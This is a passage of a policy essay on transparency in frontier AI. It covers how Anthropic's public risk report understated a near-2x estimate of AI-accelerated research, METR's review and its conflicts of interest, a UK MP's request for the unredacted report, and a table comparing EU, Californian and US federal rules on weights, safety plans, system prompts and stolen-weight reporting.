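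This secrecy doesn't protect a safeguard, because a chart of Anthropic's research speed would not help anyone get past Fable 5's filter. Kerckhoffs's warning about systems that fail when their design leaks therefore hardly applies. The problem is closer to the one with the NIST curves, where people had no way to check a claim that may well have been true.

An episode from August shows how much information can be lost between a private report and its public version. In its public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the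 private numbers that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but most readers would not guess from it that the figure was so close to two.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

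METR thus corrected the public's understanding without publishing the private data, which is a success for embedded evaluation. The public still has to trust METR, which openly gave reasons for doubt. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

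Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, had anticipated the problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that people talk too soon about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. A financial auditor checks accounts against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks that until there are, the field can't develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. METR's assessment supports this argument, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and a second expert might have chosen a different one.

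Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report on 27 November. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused a week later. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, called the redacted material highly commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

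Byrne (2026) replied that day in a second letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is good, because a document that MPs read in confidence would not speed up a competitor. Anthropic could still object that each additional reader makes a leak more likely, but it would then have to explain why it accepts that risk for METR's staff and not for a few MPs.

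### What the law requires

Lawmakers have started to decide some of these questions, mostly in texts from 2025. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on large developers of frontier models. A US presidential order of July 2025 on "woke AI" led to guidance for federal agencies that buy language models. The table compares the requirements of each text as adopted.

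| Item | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | US procurement guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developers must secure them | Developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights, and follow what they publish | Agencies should avoid demanding them where practicable |
| Safety plans and risk assessments | Full reports to the EU's AI Office; public summaries where needed | Developers must publish their safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Sellers may offer test results as evidence |
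| System prompts | Go to the AI Office with the model report | No specific duty | Sellers may disclose them to show neutrality |
| Stolen weights | Report to the AI Office within five days | Report to the state if the theft leads to death or injury | No duty |
| What may stay out of the public version | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The guidance doesn't require publication |

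None of the three requires a developer to publish the weights of its model or its filters. Only the EU directly requires developers to secure the main model's weights. This duty is in the AI Act itself, so it also applies to developers that refuse to sign the code. The code sensibly exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

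The EU code and SB 53 both allow redactions. Under the code, the AI Office generally reads the full report while the public gets a summary, which resembles the arrangement Byrne asked for. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts its published documents to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. Like METR's right to disclose redactions, this description at least lets readers know that something is missing.

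The procurement guidance treats system prompts and weights very differently, although its purpose is political neutrality rather than security. A seller can show an agency the prompt to prove that it hasn't told the model to favour one side. The seller gives up little secrecy by doing this, since so many prompts leak anyway. But the seller need not publish the prompt, so a citizen who uses the agency's chatbot may never see it.

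The rules on stolen weights leave the largest gap. If someone copied a Californian developer's best model and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require the company to report the theft to the state. If the developer follows the EU code, the AI Office should hear about the theft within five days, but the code doesn't require anyone to tell the public.
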